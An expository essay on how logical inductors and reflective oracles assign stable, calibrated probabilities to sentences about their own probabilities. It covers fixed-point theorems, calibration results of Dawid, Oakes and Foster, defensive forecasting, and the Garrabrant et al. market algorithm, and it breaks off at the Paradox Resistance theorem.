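# How logical inductors and reflective oracles assign probabilities to sentences about their own probabilities, and whether those probabilities are calibrated

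## Forecasts that are part of the world they forecast

A forecaster that is part of the world it forecasts will sometimes have to assign a probability to a claim about its own probabilities. The forecast helps determine whether such a claim is true, so giving the obvious answer tends to make it wrong. Two mathematical constructions, reflective oracles (2015) and logical inductors (2016), give stable answers.

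*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a brain scanner that can measure precisely how strongly you believe anything. A friend who owns one asks how likely you find this claim: at exactly 10am tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability of less than 80%. You might start at 95%, but if you still believe that at 10am, the claim will be false. So you drop to 5%, which makes the claim true. Intermediate probabilities do not help much either, because the claim is certainly true if you give it anything below 80% and certainly false if you give it exactly 80%.

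Garrabrant and colleagues say that your belief would swing back and forth as 10am approached and end up so close to 80% that you could no longer tell whether the scanner would read it as below 80%. This depends on your not knowing your exact degree of belief. A below-p sentence is one that is true exactly when the forecaster's probability for it on a stated day is below some number p. The friend's claim is a below-p sentence with p = 0.8.

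### Credence and calibration

A reasoner's credence in a claim is the probability the reasoner gives to it. A single credence of 80% is hard to mark right or wrong, since the claim will simply turn out true or false, so the usual check takes many credences together. Calibration is agreement between forecasts and frequencies: of the claims given probability p, about a share p turn out true. As a formula,

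(number of claims given probability p that turn out true) ÷ (number of claims given probability p) ≈ p,

and the agreement should get closer as the number of claims grows.

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to five claims and 20% to five others. If four of the first five come true and one of the second five does, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated at both levels. A second forecaster who gives 50% to all ten claims is also perfectly calibrated, because five of the ten came true, but those forecasts are of little use. Calibration is therefore a modest requirement, though failing it is still a real fault. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner whose 30% claims come true 80% of the time is not very reliable.

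Suppose you make the ten forecasts on ten mornings with the scanner. If your credence is 79% every morning, all ten claims come true, although calibration requires that 79% of them do. If your credence is 80% every morning, none come true. No fixed credence is calibrated, however long the run, because any credence below 80% makes every claim true and any other credence makes every claim false.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) summarizes a classical result due to Dawid: a Bayesian predictor is almost surely calibrated under its own probability law. The predictor is therefore calibrated if outcomes follow the distribution it believes in, but nothing guarantees that they do when they depend on its forecasts. Forecasts also seldom repeat exactly, so a practical check of calibration groups those that fall within some band, and the result can be very different depending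 on whether the band has hard edges or weights that fall off gradually.

### Unseen facts and unfinished computations

The scanner example concerns a person, whose credences somebody has to measure. Uncertainty about a computer program's credence tomorrow is of a different kind, because that credence is the output of a computation that anyone with the code and enough time could work out.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. You know exactly which program it runs, but you are unsure of the output. If the input depends on a coin toss you did not see, thinking won't help, and you have to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, you could work out the answer with enough paper, without observing anything else. Logical uncertainty is the kind in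 the second case, uncertainty about the result of a known computation or, more generally, about what follows from things you already accept.

People often estimate probabilities for mathematical facts they haven't computed. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of the 10^100th digit of π. It is natural to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, although nothing about the digit is random. Sometimes a better guess than equal odds is available. For example, before trying any divisors, it is reasonable to give a large number N a probability of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is roughly 1 in 230 for numbers near 10^100.

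Standard probability theory does not allow these guesses. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a true statement of this sort follows from any statement. So a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating it. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and it applies to computers as well as people. The theorems of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) do not form a computable set, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) concludes that no computable procedure can supply a probability function that gives every theorem probability 1. A forecaster that runs on a computer can therefore be coherent only approximately, or in the limit.

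*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a recent survey, describes a program that has to estimate whether another program will cooperate with it before it has found a proof either way. The first program is logically uncertain about the other program's code. A program that assigns a probability to a below-p sentence has the same kind of uncertainty about its own code.

### How a sentence can refer to itself

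In English the words "this very claim" do the job. Arithmetic has no such phrase, only numbers, and it is not obvious that a formal sentence can be about itself at all. Gödel's device was to give every sentence a code number, so that statements about numbers can double as statements about sentences. With that in place, the diagonal lemma holds: for every property φ that the language of arithmetic can express, there is a sentence ψ for which arithmetic proves

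ψ ↔ φ(⌜ψ⌝),

where ⌜ψ⌝ is the code number of ψ. In words, ψ holds exactly when ψ has the property φ.

Diagonalising a formula that has a blank in it means writing the formula's own code number into the blank. Diagonalising the formula "the result of diagonalising formula number __ has the property φ" produces a sentence ψ about the result of diagonalising that same formula, and that result is ψ itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) notes that ψ is not strictly self-referential, though it behaves mathematically as if it were.

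The most famous self-referential sentence is the liar, "This sentence is not true." If it is true, then things are as it describes, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it describes, so it is true. Self-reference alone does not cause the contradiction, since the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", can be consistently supposed either true or false. Its defect, if it has one, is that nothing settles which is correct.

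Tarski showed that arithmetic becomes inconsistent if it gains a truth predicate and the principle that every sentence is equivalent to the statement that it is true, because the diagonal lemma then produces a liar sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is not true. The below-p sentence does not cause this inconsistency, because it concerns the forecaster's probability rather than truth. If the forecaster is a program, then "the program's probability for sentence number x on day 100 is below 0.8" is a statement about a computation, and arithmetic can express it without a truth predicate. The diagonal lemma then gives a sentence equivalent to the statement that its own probability on day 100 is below 0.8. Whether that sentence is true can be checked by running the program up to day 100 and comparing the probability with 0.8.

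So there is no paradox like the liar's, because no probability the forecaster assigns leads to a contradiction. The only difficulty is the forecaster's, in choosing a probability. The truth-teller also has a probabilistic version, the above-p sentence, which is true exactly when the forecaster's probability for it on a stated day is above p. The forecaster has too many good answers here, since assigning a probability of 1 makes the sentence true and assigning 0 makes it false.

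### Fixed points

For each credence c between 0 and 1, let f(c) be the chance that the claim is true if the forecaster's credence is c. A forecast that remains right after the world has reacted to it is a fixed point of f, meaning a number c with f(c) = c. On a graph of f, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

If f is continuous, there is always at least one c where f(c) = c. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at c = 0, because f(0) is at least 0, and ends on or below it at c = 1, because f(1) is at most 1. Since the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

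The scanner's rule does have a break at 0.8, since f(c) = 1 for every c below 0.8 and f(c) = 0 from 0.8 upwards. The graph runs along the top of the square until 0.8, then along the bottom. The diagonal passes through the gap, so no credence is a fixed point.

There are two ways to close the gap, both common in this subject. One is to replace the jump with a steep slope. Suppose the scanner's reading can be off by up to one percentage point in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely, and the claim is now that the reading, rather than the credence itself, is below 0.8. For a credence c between 0.79 and 0.81, the chance that the claim is true is (0.81 − c)/0.02, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0. Setting this equal to c gives a fixed point at c = 0.81/1.02, or about 0.794. Someone who holds a credence of 79.4% every morning will find that the claim comes true on about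 79.4% of mornings, so the credence is calibrated. If the error is at most a tenth of a percentage point, the fixed point moves to about 0.7994, and it approaches 0.8 as the noise disappears.

The other way is to keep the jump but leave the rule undecided where it happens, so that f can take any value from 0 to 1 when c is exactly 0.8. The graph then includes the whole vertical segment at c = 0.8, and the diagonal crosses it at height 0.8. This makes 0.8 a fixed point in the sense that it is one of the values allowed there. In practice, this requires a source of randomness that makes the claim true with probability 0.8 when the credence is exactly 0.8.

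A forecaster has to deal with many claims at once, and some of them may refer to each other, so a curve in a square is not enough. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every continuous map from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex region into itself, in any finite number of dimensions. Kakutani's theorem of 1941 extends this to maps that send each point to a non-empty convex subset of the region, provided the graph of the map is closed. A fixed point is then a point that belongs to the set it is sent to. The fixed point need not be unique under either theorem, and the above-p sentence, for example, has several.

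### Logical inductors and reflective oracles

Garrabrant and colleagues built logical inductors to answer how a reasoner who cannot work out all the consequences of the axioms should assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices for logical sentences that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Good behaviour on self-referential sentences is one of many consequences of this definition. The existence proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which requires the traders' orders to vary continuously with the prices, even though the truth value of a below-p sentence still jumps when its price reaches p.

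Reflective oracles came out of game theory. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) asked how an agent could treat the other players in a game as ordinary parts of its environment. Their example is Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs that can perfectly predict each other, no pair of choices is consistent, because the losing player would foresee the loss and switch. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by telling a program whether another program's chance of outputting 1 is above or below a threshold, even if that program consults the same oracle, and it may answer at random when the chance equals the threshold. The existence of such an oracle follows from an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

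The two constructions are stable but have different drawbacks. A logical inductor is computable, but its guarantees concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues regard their algorithm as impractical. A reflective oracle is exact from the start, but it is an idealised device whose answers no one could get by running a program. Kusum notes that the best one can do is choose an oracle that is limit computable, meaning that a program's guesses about it eventually converge, though there is no known point at which they are good enough. Researchers have since used such oracles in prediction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) seeks a universal predictor that belongs to the class of machines it predicts, and Kusum studies one whose hypotheses can use its own forecasts.

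## A sequence that always does what the forecaster thought less likely

In the scanner example no fixed credence was calibrated, but a forecaster is free to change the number from day to day. To see whether that helps, move the threshold to one half. Each day the forecaster announces a probability p for the next bit being 1, and the bit then follows this rule:

bit = 1 if p < 0.5, and bit = 0 if p ≥ 0.5.

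So each day's claim is a below-p sentence with the threshold at 0.5, and the bit is always the one the forecaster thought less likely. (At exactly 0.5 neither is less likely, and the rule gives 0.)

Suppose the forecaster alternates between 0.49 and 0.51, so the bits run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. After 1,000 days, all 500 forecasts of 0.49 were followed by a 1 and all 500 forecasts of 0.51 by a 0, so each value is off by 0.51. But if all forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55 are grouped together, the average forecast is 0.50 and the frequency of 1s is exactly one half, so whether the record looks badly or perfectly calibrated depends on how finely the forecasts are grouped.

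### Why every deterministic forecaster fails

A sharp test of calibration counts a forecast fully or not at all, depending on which side of a threshold it falls. Of the two tests that matter here, one counts only the days with forecasts below 0.5, and the other counts the remaining days.

A forecaster is deterministic if the past bits fix its next forecast. With no history, it produces a first forecast, and the rule sets the first bit to 1 if that forecast is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. The forecaster then uses that bit to produce its second forecast, and so on forever. At least one of the two groups of days, those with forecasts below 0.5 and the rest, is infinite. In the first group, the frequency of 1s is 1 and the average forecast is under 0.5. In the second, the frequency is 0 and the average forecast is at least 0.5. Whichever group is infinite, the gap is at least one half, and more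 data will not shrink it. No deterministic forecaster therefore passes every sharp test on every sequence. Anyone who can run the forecaster's program can compute the sequence in advance, so the argument doesn't require an opponent who can read minds.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) makes the point with weather that is partly random. If the forecast for rain is x, then it rains with probability f(x), where f(x) = x + 1/2 for x up to 1/2 and f(x) = 1 − x for larger x. Like the scanner's rule, f has a jump and no fixed point, so if the forecaster keeps using any value x, the frequency of rain on those days converges to f(x), which differs from x. For example, it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast.

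In Oakes's example, a forecaster who always announced 50.1% would see rain on 49.9% of days, which is a small error. The all-or-nothing rule above causes much larger errors, because every forecast differs from the outcome by at least one half. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, credit that rule to Dawid, who also published on the problem in 1985.

### What a Bayesian expects of himself

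Oakes was settling a question that Dawid had left open three years earlier in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Dawid considered a forecaster who starts with a probability distribution over everything that might happen and updates it each day on what he has learned. A set of test days can be chosen by any method, as long as each day is included or excluded before its outcome is known. Dawid proved that, with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own distribution, the difference between the share of test days on which the event occurred and the average forecast over all the test days tends to 0 as the number of test days grows without limit.

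This is because the forecaster expects each day's error, the outcome minus the forecast, to be zero on average given everything he knows that morning. The errors on the test days are therefore like winnings from bounded bets in a fair game, and their average tends to zero over a long run. The test days must be chosen before their outcomes are known, because otherwise someone could pick only the dry ones. Sharp tests meet this condition because the forecast is already known when the choice is made. So the forecaster is certain that he will pass tests that Oakes and Dawid later showed he can fail.

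The theorem allows exceptions to which the forecaster gives probability zero, and the contrary sequence is one of them, so there is no contradiction. He gave each actual bit a probability of at most one half, so he gave the first n bits together a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. That is less than one in a million after 20 days, and it approaches zero as n grows.

Dawid was unhappy with his own theorem. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and he thought a sensible person should not give probability zero to something that happens. Suppose that, over many days, 80% of temperatures turn out above the forecaster's stated medians. The forecaster's own distribution treats each of these events as an independent coin toss, so he has to attribute the whole record to bad luck. If he corrects his future forecasts for the bias, he is no longer following his original distribution, so Dawid concluded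 that the correction is incoherent. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane did not find the forecaster's confidence unreasonable, and pointed out that no finite run of bad results contradicts a claim about a limit.

The conflict would vanish if some coherent distribution were calibrated on every sequence. Dawid doubted that such a distribution exists but did not rule it out, and Oakes later proved that none does.

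### Drawing the forecast at random

The argument against deterministic forecasters depends on the bit being a function of the forecast. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) let the forecaster draw each forecast at random. They proved that some method then brings the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together, whatever sequence of events Nature has picked.

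*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a later, simpler way to do this. Forecasts are restricted to an evenly spaced grid, such as whole percentages. For each value on the grid, the forecaster keeps a running excess, the number of 1s seen after that forecast minus the number expected from it. If some value has an excess of exactly zero, the forecaster announces that value. Otherwise, because the excess cannot be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, there must be two neighbouring values with a positive excess at the lower one and a negative excess at the higher one. The forecaster picks one of these two at random, with odds inversely proportional to the sizes of their excesses.

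Suppose the forecaster has used 0.49 a hundred times and seen 52 ones, an excess of +3, and has used 0.50 a hundred times and seen 44 ones, an excess of −6. The method is to draw 0.49 with probability 2/3 and 0.50 with probability 1/3. To see whether this makes the record worse, multiply each excess by the new error (the bit minus the forecast) and take the average over the draw:

(2/3)(3)(bit − 0.49) + (1/3)(−6)(bit − 0.50) = 2 × 0.01 = 0.02.

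Because the bit cancels out, the new error will on average barely add to the old ones, whether the bit is 0 or 1. Repeating this every day keeps the excesses small relative to the number of days. A slight variant of the method guarantees a long-run average error of at most half the grid spacing, which here is half a percentage point.

The cancellation requires the bit to be the same whichever forecast is drawn. An opponent may know the method, the whole history and the odds of 2/3 and 1/3, but must choose the bit without knowing the result of the draw. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe this usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. If the opponent can wait for the draw, the guarantee no longer holds. After a forecast of 0.49 the opponent plays 1 and the excess grows from 3 to 3.51, and after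 a forecast of 0.50 the opponent plays 0 and the shortfall grows from 6 to 6.5.

Randomising does not help with a sentence about the forecast actually issued, because the sentence's truth depends on the draw, just as the choice of an opponent who waits to see the draw does. "The number announced today is below 0.5" is false if the number drawn is 0.5 or more and true otherwise, so every announced number still misses by at least one half. Randomising would help with a sentence about the odds, such as "the forecaster is more likely than not to announce a number below 0.5", because the draw does not affect its truth. Keeping the forecast secret until the event was settled would also help, but Kakade and Foster (2008) point out in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* that this would make it hard for a weather forecaster to publish forecasts.

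### Tests without hard edges

The other way out keeps the forecasts deterministic and public, and changes the tests. Kakade and Foster, in work first presented in 2004, write the error of a forecaster over T days as

(1/T) × the sum over all days of w(forecast) × (outcome − forecast),

where w is a function that gives each forecast a weight between 0 and 1. A sharp test uses a w that is always 0 or 1, so the weight has to jump somewhere. In a continuous test the weight changes gradually with the forecast, so tiny differences barely matter.

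The basic continuous test is a ramp. For a threshold y and a small width δ, the weight of a forecast x is

- 0 if x ≤ y,
- (x − y)/δ if y < x ≤ y + δ,
- 1 if x > y + δ.

On a ramp with threshold 0.5 and width δ = 0.01, a forecast of 0.503 gets weight 0.3, and any forecast of 0.51 or more gets weight 1. A very narrow ramp is almost a sharp test, but two forecasts that differ by much less than δ still get nearly the same weight. The smaller of a rising ramp and a falling one forms a window with sloping sides. Kusum uses such windows to state a calibration theorem for the reflective predictor, and adopts the ramp from Garrabrant and colleagues, who use it for logical inductors.

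Kakade and Foster proved that a single deterministic forecasting rule can make the error tend to zero on every sequence, for every test whose weight has a bounded slope. The rule does not have to be chosen to suit how narrow the test is.

#### Why a suitable forecast always exists

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer explain this with a betting game. The forecast p is the price of a share that pays 1 if the next bit is 1. A sceptic announces in advance how many shares, S(p), to buy at each possible price, with negative numbers meaning sales. The forecaster then sets the price, the bit is revealed, and the sceptic gains S(p) × (bit − p). A sceptic who gets rich this way has shown that the forecasts are bad. Vovk and colleagues proved that if S is continuous, the forecaster can always choose a price at which the sceptic gains nothing, whatever the bit is.

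The proof uses the same fixed-point argument. The function that sends each price p to p + S(p), capped to stay between 0 and 1, is a continuous map from that interval into itself, so it leaves some price unchanged. At that price, either S(p) = 0 and the sceptic does not trade, or the price is 1 and the sceptic is still buying, or the price is 0 and the sceptic is still selling. Nobody can profit by buying at 1 or selling at 0.

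A sceptic who buys one share at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any other price gains at least 0.5 every day on the contrary sequence. For this sceptic, S jumps from +1 to −1 without passing through zero. If S instead falls steadily from +1 at a price of 0.50 to −1 at 0.51, the sceptic does not trade at 0.505, so the forecaster should set that price.

A forecaster who announced 0.505 every day would see only 0s, and another sceptic would profit by selling. The forecaster therefore has to guard against many sceptics at once, each of whom watches a different range of forecasts and bets more heavily as errors accumulate there. A weighted sum of continuous strategies is still continuous, so by the same argument there is a price at which the sceptics as a group cannot gain. In a simplified version, their combined stake at a price p is the sum of all past errors, with more weight on errors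 from forecasts closer to p. If the only past forecasts are 0.49, followed by a 1, and 0.51, followed by a 0, the errors are +0.51 and −0.51. They have equal weight at 0.50 and cancel there, so the next forecast is 0.50.

Vovk and colleagues point out that such a forecaster's forecasts must approach 0.5 on the contrary sequence. Each bit is still the opposite of what the forecaster thought more likely, but a continuous test gives almost equal weight to forecasts just below and just above 0.5, so the errors of about +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. The fixed alternation between 0.49 and 0.51 would fail a continuous test whose weight rises from 0 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.51, because that test counts only the forecasts of 0.51, all of which were followed by a 0.

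*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the continuous method to Leonid Levin and credits its rediscovery to Kakade and Foster and to Vovk's group. The survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) derives many notions of calibration from this method, along with ways to combine expert advice.

#### Forecasts that the world can read

Foster and Hart (2018) give a definition closer to everyday practice in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*. They compare each forecast with what happened on all days with similar forecasts, giving less weight to days whose forecasts were less similar. In their example, it rained on 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but over all 300 days it rained on 90, or 30%.

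For any tolerance above zero and any limit on how steeply the weights may change, Foster and Hart construct a deterministic procedure that eventually keeps the average smoothed error within the tolerance. The procedure needs data from only a fixed number of recent days, and all its forecasts can lie on a finite grid. The guarantee holds even if the forecasts are "leaky", meaning that whoever controls the outcome sees the forecast first. Sentences about the forecast actually issued require a guarantee that holds under leakage, which randomised forecasts cannot provide. Foster and Hart also show that if the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast, most of the procedure's forecasts must be close to fixed points of that function.

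This kind of calibration is probably hard to compute when there are many possible outcomes. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, showed that an algorithm for it with running time polynomial in the number of outcomes and in the precision would also give a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria of games. Most researchers think no such fast way exists. With only two outcomes, a forecaster can find the right probability by repeatedly halving an interval, and Vovk and colleagues needed only ten halvings per forecast in their experiments.

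Randomised forecasts and continuous tests are closely related. Someone who hears a deterministic forecast of 0.8606 can privately round it to 0.87 with probability 0.06 and to 0.86 otherwise. Kakade and Foster show that forecasts rounded this way also pass sharp tests, up to an error of about the rounding width, as long as the rounding stays private. They add that this holds even if the opponent knows the forecast almost exactly. V'yugin's *On Calibration Error of Randomized Forecasting Algorithms* proves that there are sequences on which no such rounding brings the error far below the rounding width.

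### Is continuity a fair requirement?

One could object that continuity is required only to make the theorem true. The contrary sequence still does what the forecaster thought less likely every day, and the proposed remedy is to stop using the tests that detect this.

Vovk and colleagues reply that an observer who can measure forecasts only to finite precision cannot detect the failure either, once the forecasts are close enough to 0.5. They also conjecture that every natural law of classical probability corresponds to a continuous betting strategy. If so, giving up the sharp tests would lose little of interest. The point about precision is convincing for physical instruments such as a brain scanner, but less so for programs, since a program can compare another program's output with 0.5 exactly, and an arithmetical sentence can describe the result. However, the theorems allow the sentence's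 truth value to change abruptly as the forecast crosses 0.5, and require only the test that grades the forecasts to be continuous.

Whether continuous calibration is good enough depends on how people use the forecasts. Suppose a traveller carries an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. If the weather always does what the forecaster thought less likely, this traveller gets soaked on every rainy day and carries the umbrella on every dry one, and would do better by tossing a coin. Foster and Hart (2021) argue that a traveller with a 50% threshold is almost indifferent when the forecast is close to 50%, and so might as well shift gradually from never carrying the umbrella to always carrying it as the forecast rises through that range. Continuous calibration is all that people who act this way need. People who insist on a hard cutoff do lose out, and a deterministic forecaster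 cannot prevent that loss.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also treats continuity as a natural requirement for a calibration measure, because the standard measure, which sorts forecasts by their exact value, can change drastically when the forecasts hardly change. If a forecaster says 0.5 on 1,000 days and 500 of the bits are 1, the measured error is zero. If the forecasts are instead a billionth lower on the days with a 1 and a billionth higher on the others, as happens with the contrary sequence, the error is about one half.

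A more worrying problem is that the forecaster might improve its score by announcing something other than its actual credence. Foster and Hart say their method is better described as "backcasting", since it repairs the past record without predicting anything about tomorrow. Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure for sequential forecasts can completely remove the incentive to misreport if it also separates calibrated forecasts from miscalibrated ones. Suppose n fair coin tosses are followed by n bits that are certain to be 1, and by a rare chance every toss comes up 0. If the forecaster honestly announces 1 for the remaining bits, its record will contain n forecasts of one half that were all followed by a 0. If it keeps announcing one half instead, its record will look perfectly calibrated, because half of those forecasts will have been followed by a 1.

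The incentive to forecast dishonestly can be made very small, however. Starting from smooth calibration error, Gokul and colleagues build a measure under which the ratio of honest forecasts' expected error to that of the best dishonest forecasts approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of days grows. Their result assumes that the outcomes follow a distribution that the forecaster knows and cannot influence. The contrary sequence violates that assumption, since any probability the forecaster announces makes the chance of a 1 either 0 or 1, and no announcement would be honest.

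## "This sentence is priced below 80 cents today": how a logical inductor answers

In the betting game of Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, a sceptic bets on one bit a day and soon learns the result. A logical inductor offers bets on every sentence of a formal language at once, and a result may come years later or never. The same solution works for both. The bettors commit to strategies that vary continuously with the price, and the forecaster then picks the price.

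### Shares, theorems and traders

Every sentence φ has a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the inductor lists a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, and traders can buy or sell any number of shares, including fractions, at that price. A price of 80 cents is a credence of 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues picture someone filling in a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a new column each day.

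A logical inductor gets its information about what is true from a deductive process, a program that publishes a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. In the standard example, the day-n list contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The inductor should give theorems high prices well before the process publishes them.

The published sentences gradually narrow down what could be true. A world is any assignment of true or false to all sentences. It is plausible on day n if it assigns true to every sentence published by then and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world can still be impossible. For example, it may assign true to both "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is an 8" until the deductive process publishes something that rules this out.

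A trader is a program that writes its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. Each order is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into a number of shares. The formula can use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and 1/max(1, x), a form of division in which the denominator is never less than 1. All of these are continuous, so the size of an order never jumps when a price changes slightly.

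One simple trader compares φ with "not not φ", which means the same thing. It buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, with the number equal to the price difference in dollars. If the prices are 50 and 60 cents, it buys a tenth of a share at 50 cents and sells a tenth at 60 cents, for a certain profit of one cent. The trader only supplies this formula and the market fills in the prices, so the trader doesn't need to compute them or have any opinion about φ.

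### What it means to exploit the market

Anyone who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can profit by betting against someone who hasn't. A computable market therefore can't prevent all trading profits, so the criterion rules out only unlimited profit from limited risk.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 20, the trader's largest possible loss is $9.50, on day 19, when its 19 shares are still worthless in some plausible worlds. On day 20 its 20 shares are worth $20 in every plausible world, so it is $10 ahead. It gains another 50 cents every day after that and is $500 ahead by day 1,000.

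In general, let Tᵢ be the trader's purchases and sales on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the value of everything it holds on day n in the world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), for all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound.

This definition also counts profits on sentences that never pay out. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total, and the deductive process later publishes "φ or ψ". At least one of the two sentences is then true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence is ever proved. A trader who could keep doing this would exploit the market.

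A market is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means computable in polynomial time, though Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that this limit is not crucial. A slower-growing time limit would give a market that learns fewer patterns but runs faster.

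When a logical inductor is right about its own prices, it is because some trader would otherwise make unlimited money. The logical induction criterion has no separate requirement about calibration or self-reference.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for every deductive process there is a computable market that meets the criterion. Their algorithm merges all efficiently computable traders into one, then finds prices that this combined trader cannot exploit.

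#### Defeating one trader

Take a trader whose order formula for day n is known. The formula involves a finite number of sentences, say m, so their prices form a point in an m-dimensional cube. The proof adjusts them by the rule that Vovk and colleagues used for a single price, applied to all m sentences at once:

new price of φ = max(0, min(1, price of φ + shares of φ bought at these prices)).

The rule adds shares to prices, which Garrabrant and colleagues admit is odd, but it works. The trader's formula is continuous, so the rule is too, and by Brouwer's theorem it leaves some point of the cube unchanged.

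At that point, as in the game with one price, the trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it at $1, or sells it at $0. The trader therefore cannot make money from the day's orders in any world, plausible or not.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point but doesn't locate it, and its coordinates may be irrational. The algorithm therefore tries every list of rational prices in turn until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, however the m sentences turn out. The search always ends, because there are rational points arbitrarily close to the fixed point, and the trader's gain changes only slightly near it. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

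#### Merging all the traders

To list the efficient traders, the algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for as many steps as its polynomial allows and ignores any output that is not a valid order. Every efficient trader appears on this list, and the first n traders on the list are active on day n.

The algorithm gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any order that could take the trader's total losses beyond b in some plausible world. Without budgets, preventing the traders' combined orders from winning without limit would not be enough, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains. A trader whose losses would never have reached b trades exactly as it would without a budget.

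Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader would need, so the algorithm includes a copy of every trader for every whole number of dollars. It multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ and adds everything up. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result a trading firm. The infinitely many copies are not a problem, because beyond some size that the algorithm can work out, a larger budget makes no difference to that day's orders. The most that all the copies together can lose is

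the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b, which is $2.

On each day n, the algorithm forms the firm's combined order and searches for prices at which that order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world, so the firm never gets $1 ahead. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. The firm would then receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 on everything else, so its own profit would be unlimited. This contradicts the $1 limit, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

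### Where the algorithm needs continuity

The traders' continuity matters only in the first part of the algorithm, where Brouwer's theorem and the search for rational prices near the fixed point both require it. Budgeting the traders and adding up their orders use only the permitted operations, so the firm's order is also continuous.

The algorithm still works when a sentence's truth value changes abruptly with its price, because the limit on the firm's gains holds in every world, including worlds that give the sentence the wrong truth value. The algorithm can therefore price a sentence about its own price without first working out how that price affects whether the sentence is true.

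No market could meet the criterion if traders could change their trades abruptly at a particular price, just as a sceptic who switched abruptly at 0.5 always won on the contrary sequence. With a new below-80-cents sentence every day, a trader could exploit any market by buying one share when the price was below 80 cents and selling one otherwise, as long as it limited the number of bets awaiting a result.

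Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on how precisely a trader can observe prices. A small enough price change hardly affects any given order. How small it must be can change from day to day, since a trader can use a formula that rises from 0 to 1 over a price range of 0.01 on day 100 and 0.001 on day 1,000. The algorithm receives the formula before it sets the price, however steep the formula is.

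They also mention ways to relax the requirement. For example, traders could specify a range of acceptable trades at the price where they switch from buying to selling, which fills in the jump instead of smoothing it. Reflective oracles fill in the jump too, and *bounded oracle induction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that researchers could perhaps have discovered logical induction by starting from them, since Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's. The post then rebuilds the algorithm with a bounded version of such an oracle.

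### The price of a below-p sentence

Choose a rational number p strictly between 0 and 1. For each day n, the diagonal lemma supplies a below-p sentence χₙ for which the theory proves

χₙ ↔ (Pₙ(χₙ) < p).

Each day n has its own sentence, χₙ, which is about χₙ's price on that day. χₙ is quick to write down even if its price takes a very long time to compute, because the sentence contains only the market's program and the number n. Traders therefore have time to place orders for it.

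The Paradox Resistance theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues states that

Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n → ∞.

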